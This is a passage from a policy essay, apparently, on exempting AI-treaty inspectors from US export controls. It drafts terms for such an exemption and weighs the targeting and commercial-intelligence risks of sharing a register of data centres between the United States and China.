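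Those officials could use one of the rule's existing exemptions as a model. It covers chips that a data centre uses only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if someone files an online report. BIS decided that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. It could write a similar exemption for software and technology that a data centre uses only for verification. Without one, an American company might need a licence to update the monitoring software on advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre that served large Chinese customers. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so companies and researchers could ask for this exemption now.

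### Draft terms for an AI exemption

A permanent exemption would need to settle who receives the data, what it contains, what they may do with it, who else may see it and how the permission ends. It might read:

> Exporters may release the technology listed in the annex to the named monitoring body, its staff and its inspectors, whatever their nationality, to verify declarations under the agreement. The body may give member governments its conclusions, but may pass on the technology itself only with BIS's written consent. BIS will not use the technology, or any information that accompanies it, to enforce export controls. BIS may end this permission on 90 days' notice, or suspend it immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency.

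The exemption would cover sharing with an inspection body and its staff, as the OPCW paragraph does. Covering staff of every nationality would prevent the problem that Anthropic's foreign employees faced in June. The exemption would also need to override the Entity List for inspectors seconded from listed organisations such as BAAI, or the inspection body would have to avoid hiring them. Congress would probably object less if BIS reviewed inspectors' names in advance, as the United States can do for chemical inspectors.

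The annex should list data fields by name. Detailed network layouts, attestation logs and training configurations would be good candidates because inspectors can use them and their legal status is doubtful. Chip design files should stay out because inspectors do not need them. The security module's source code is a harder case, because the body's own experts might need it but releasing it to dozens of staff would be an obvious risk. BIS could leave it out of the annex and let an agency arrange a supervised review under paragraph (b).

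A closed list would need a procedure for changing it. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body alter some thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. A similar procedure for the annex would let inspectors respond to a new training method without waiting for a full rule. BIS would also need to accept the new field, since an international body can't amend American regulations.

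The limit on how monitoring data may be used would bind the US government as well as China's. Without it, Chinese operators might withhold the serial numbers of their Nvidia chips for fear of being put on the Entity List. Other states would have the same concern after the November rule. BIS can promise not to use the data in its own cases, but a BIS regulation does not bind federal prosecutors, so a promise that covered them would need a statute. The promise would also make enforcement harder, because Washington would sometimes learn about a smuggling network through the monitoring body and have to prove the case with other evidence.

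This exemption conflicts with the draft by Scher and colleagues on onward transfer, because the draft would give both governments the data itself. Beijing might not accept being told only that a cluster in Virginia matched its declaration. BIS could name the two governments as recipients, but the exemption would then cover much more than the OPCW's does, and American officials would have little control over who in Beijing read a wiring plan.

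A compromise would let each government choose some of the inspectors and set some of their tests, while the raw files stayed on site. China could then trust the people doing the analysis even though it could not keep the data. An inspector could still remember useful details and describe them at home. The chemical weapons treaty relies on secrecy agreements and the threat of sanctions to deter this, and an AI agreement probably could not do much better.

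Section 740.2 lets BIS revoke any license exception immediately, so the notice period would need an exemption from that section. BIS could write the exemption itself, but a later administration could repeal it. Congress could give a stronger guarantee by requiring notice in the statute. The 30-day suspension would let the President respond quickly, without ending the whole exchange, if, say, an inspector turned out to be working for Chinese military intelligence.

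### What a rival could learn from uncontrolled data

The most serious objection to pooling data applies to information that could be shared without an exemption. A register of American data centres would show the Chinese government where each site is and how much AI computing power it has. In a war, the register would be a list of targets for missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks. In peacetime, updates every 90 days on chips and power use would show which American companies were expanding and when they might be preparing large training runs, and Beijing could pass this on to Chinese companies.

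Export controls probably don't cover site addresses, chip counts or power totals, so they do little to stop China from using shared monitoring data to choose sites to target. Refusing to exempt AI inspectors from the controls would keep wiring plans out of the shared data but leave in the information that identifies targets. Reducing that risk depends on what data the agreement collects.

The draft treaty adds to the concern about targeting because it would concentrate almost all AI chips in fewer buildings, making each one a more valuable target. The chips would move to declared facilities, partly so that members could disable them if a country broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up America's lead in AI, because they think an uncontrolled race is much more dangerous. Readers who see less danger in such a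 race have less reason to accept these drawbacks.

Rivals have exchanged targeting information before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. Knowing where the missiles were did not make a first strike safe, because both sides had enough weapons to retaliate. Data centres, by contrast, belong to companies, have only commercial security and could be damaged by an attack short of war, such as sabotage of a power line.

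The list would reveal more about small sites than large ones. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know the large AI data centres already, so the agencies would learn little from an official address. Neither government can easily find the other's smaller sites, and a forbidden training run would also be easiest to hide there. The entries most useful for verification are therefore often the most useful to an attacker too.

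The monitoring body could reduce the risk by keeping the exact addresses to itself and telling governments only how many chips were in each region. Governments would then have trouble using their own satellites to look for cheating, because they could not tell whether a building they had found was on the register. The body could solve this by letting Beijing submit the coordinates of a suspicious building and telling it only whether the building was a declared site. China would learn little about places it had not already found. The body would need to limit the number of queries, or a government could find the declared sites in Texas by checking every industrial estate there.

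Industrial intelligence is easier to obscure than a location. The body could give governments national totals instead of figures for each company, or release company figures a year late. The delay would not hinder the search for a forbidden run as long as inspectors saw the figures immediately. But governments would again have to trust the inspectors, and the United States and China may each decide they would rather give away some commercial information than depend on a body they do not control.

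The objection applies in both directions, which may make a register easier for Washington to accept, because it would also tell American agencies a good deal about China's chips. If Beijing used its own laws to withhold those fields, the United States would be giving up the addresses without receiving much in return. An American negotiator could guard against this by making each upload depend on the other side's, field by field, but a dispute over one field could then stop the exchange of all the others.
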